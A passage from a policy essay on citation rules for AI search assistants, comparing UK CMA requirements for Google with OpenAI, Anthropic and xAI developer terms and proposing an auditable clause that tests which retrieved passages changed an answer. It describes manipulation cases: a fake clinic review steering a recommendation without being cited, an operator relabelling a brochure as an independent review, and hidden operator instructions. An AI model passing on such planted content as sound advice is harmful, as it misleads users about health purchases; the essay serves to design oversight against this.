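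The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that Google's public explanation should cover how it decides what to attribute, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can identify mistakes. But the CMA declined to require a dedicated complaints process, because a significant share of the several billion websites in Google's index might use it.

Google argued that it needed no attribution rule because publishers who feel badly credited can withdraw their content. That option gives Google a reason to keep publishers happy, but publishers and readers want different things. A hospital gains visitors when an answer links to its page, even if the page did not influence the answer. A manufacturer whose fake review shaped an answer without being cited has achieved its aim. Neither has much reason to complain, so pressure from publishers will probably not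 correct the errors that matter most for manipulation.

### Terms for developers and government suppliers

OpenAI's documentation requires developers who display web results, or information from them, to show citations within the text as "prominent, clickable links". It has no instruction to show users the full list of addresses the model consulted. Anthropic's September 2025 documentation has a similar rule. Anthropic's web search always produces citations, each with up to 150 characters of the cited text. xAI lets developers switch off the links within the text, and any annotations that remain do not connect sources to particular statements.

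OpenAI's guide to formatting citations says that they help readers verify the accuracy of a response, which concerns whether the sources support it. OpenAI's search documentation goes further in one place, describing the positions in a response "where those sources were used". It gives no test of use, so the phrase is better read as describing where the citations appear than as promising that the sources influenced the response.

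Citations to an operator's own documents are easier to abuse. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, these citations show whatever source and title the developer supplied. An operator could upload a manufacturer's brochure as "Independent clinical review", and the assistant would cite it under that title.

Developers owe these duties to OpenAI or Anthropic, so a reader who sees no citations has to rely on those companies to notice and act.

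The US government has some influence as a customer. *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, discusses White House guidance from December 2025 on the AI tools that agencies buy. The guidance includes transparency about citation practices, but it would help the public only if suppliers made the same changes to their ordinary products.

### Comparing the rules

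| Rule | What people must be able to see | Level of disclosure | Support or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That they are dealing with an AI | None of the five | Neither |
| Regulation (EU) 2024/900 | Sponsor and targeting logic, in political advertisements | Sponsorship | Neither |
| CMA's rule for Google | Clear, accurate attribution and a way to reach the page | Cited sources | Neither by name |
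| OpenAI's search terms | Prominent, clickable citations | Cited sources | Support, as a stated purpose |
| Anthropic's search terms | Visible, clickable citations | Cited sources | Neither |

None of these rules requires an assistant to show users everything it retrieved, the passages its model received, or how much each one mattered.

### A clause that an auditor could test

A stricter duty would have to specify what the provider must record, what counts as influence and how many failures are acceptable. Here is a hypothetical clause:

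For 90 days, the provider must keep the full text its model received for each answer. Every citation must point to a passage in that text that supports the cited statement. The answer must cite any passage whose removal would change its main recommendation. If several passages contain the same claim, and removing all of them would change the recommendation, the answer must cite at least one.

An auditor could test it like this:

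1. Choose answers at random from the provider's log.
2. Look for each cited passage in the saved text.
3. Check that the passage supports the statement.
4. Run the same version of the model five times on the saved text, then five times without each passage or group. Count a passage or group as influential if the recommendation appears in at least four of the first five runs and at most one of the second five.
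5. Check that the answer cites something from every influential group.

Suppose the log for a question about tiredness contains two copies of the fake clinic review, a hospital page and three other passages. The answer recommends the manufacturer's pill and cites only the hospital page, which says that some patients take it. The auditor finds nothing wrong in steps 2 and 3. In step 4, the model recommends the pill in all five runs with the full text, and still does so when the auditor removes either copy of the review. When both are removed, it recommends the pill only once. The answer breaches the clause because it cites neither copy.

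Testing six passages and one group takes 40 runs per answer, so testing 400 answers of this length would take 16,000 runs, a small number for a company that answers millions of questions a day. The rule might allow 5% of answers to omit an influential source. If the auditor found omissions in 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%), the chance of finding at least that many at a true rate of 5% would be only about 2%.

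Steps 2 and 3 require only the log. Step 4 also requires access to the model, so the provider would have to keep each version available for 90 days or run the test under supervision. The saved text would include the operator's instructions, which the auditor could remove in the same way. If the recommendation then disappeared, the auditor would have found that a hidden instruction caused it.

An assistant that relied on the fake review and cited it would still comply fully with the clause, and a source that slanted the tone of an answer without changing its recommendation would not count as influential.

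### Objections to a stricter duty

Google's warning about dozens of irrelevant links applies to rules that require displaying everything a system retrieved. The clause avoids most of this problem because it gives the auditor the full text and requires citations only for passages that changed the recommendation or that the assistant chose to cite. Long research reports would be harder to handle because they contain many claims, each of which might depend on different pages.

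Google called its methods for ensuring factual accuracy a business secret, and complained that it would have to reveal them while its rivals revealed nothing. The CMA lets Google leave commercial information out of its public explanations if publishing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests. Google must tell the regulator what it left out and why. A confidential audit could work the same way. The CMA dropped its request for accuracy figures in response to the complaint about rivals, partly because users could not compare Google's figures with anyone else's. That is a reason to apply a duty to all large assistants, but the CMA can use this power only on companies it has designated as having strategic market status.

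Google also warned that people could use information about its methods to game its systems. Public influence scores would be especially useful to a manufacturer, which could edit its fake review and watch the score change. The UK rule carries some of this risk too, because it requires Google to tell each publisher how often its pages appear in AI answers and how often people click on them. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who puts content on the web, which would include the company behind the fake clinic. But manipulators can already learn a lot by asking an assistant questions and reading its citations, so hiding the sources from everyone would hurt honest readers more than manipulators. It makes more sense to show readers the citations and give the scores only to auditors.

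*Privacy.* A log of everything a model received would contain questions about illness, debt and relationships, and sometimes text from people's own emails or files. For a general audit, the provider could keep a small random sample, remove account details and delete the rest. But an investigator who receives a complaint needs the text behind that particular answer, which the sample would almost certainly not include. As a compromise, the provider could keep the text behind every answer for a few days, and longer only if the user reports a problem. This would protect privacy better than the 90 days in the sample clause, but the text would be gone if someone took the pill for a month before realising it did not work.
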